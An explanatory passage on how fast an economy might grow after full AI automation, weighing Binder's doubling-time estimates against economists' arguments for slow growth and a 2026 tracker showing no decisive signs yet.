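Competition of this kind is a good reason to doubt that every government would keep restrictions in place for decades, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would do so for the first few years. A state that allows robots can't grow this fast unless it has the whole chain of industries, from mines to chip factories, or can buy what it lacks from places that have it. If a country restricts the growth of the only factory making an essential part, the restriction affects every customer.

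Some readers ask who would buy so many goods. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could support at least three doublings. After that, growth might depend on demand for things like weapons or space projects. People may also choose to consume more and invest less along the way. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This figure seems to leave out lags and depletion, since half of the combined rate of 0.59 would give a doubling time of 28 months.

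### Why many economists expect slow growth

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect it to add at most a few percentage points to output or growth. According to Binder, one of the best-known estimates, a gain of about 1 percent in US GDP over ten years, is based on AI's abilities staying at roughly their 2023 level. Such an estimate can be accurate for the AI of 2023 and still be of little use for predicting the effects of full automation.

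Economists who assume full automation get very different results. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a range of growth models and concludes that automating production alone, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would raise growth dramatically.

Other models produce slow growth because they keep the physical economy separate. The economics podcast Justified Posteriors discusses one, developed with the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In this model, output levels off no matter how much AI there is, because thinking can't replace physical production. If AI could also build and run robots, the physical sector would grow too, and output would no longer level off for that reason.

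Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that growth is unlikely to run far above 3 percent a year, since advanced economies struggle to sustain even that. This is a good reason to expect modest growth if AI remains a tool that people use, but a weaker one under full automation, because economies have struggled to grow quickly partly for lack of workers. The essay also argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. Binder's oil figures support that, but other sources of energy could replace the oil.

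A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thinks the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but are little help in judging how likely it is. Binder's claim is only about what would happen after full automation. The Stanford tracker follows 12 signs that the economy might be heading that way, and in July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence. Output and productivity were growing at about their usual rates, and electricity generation only slightly faster than its historical average.
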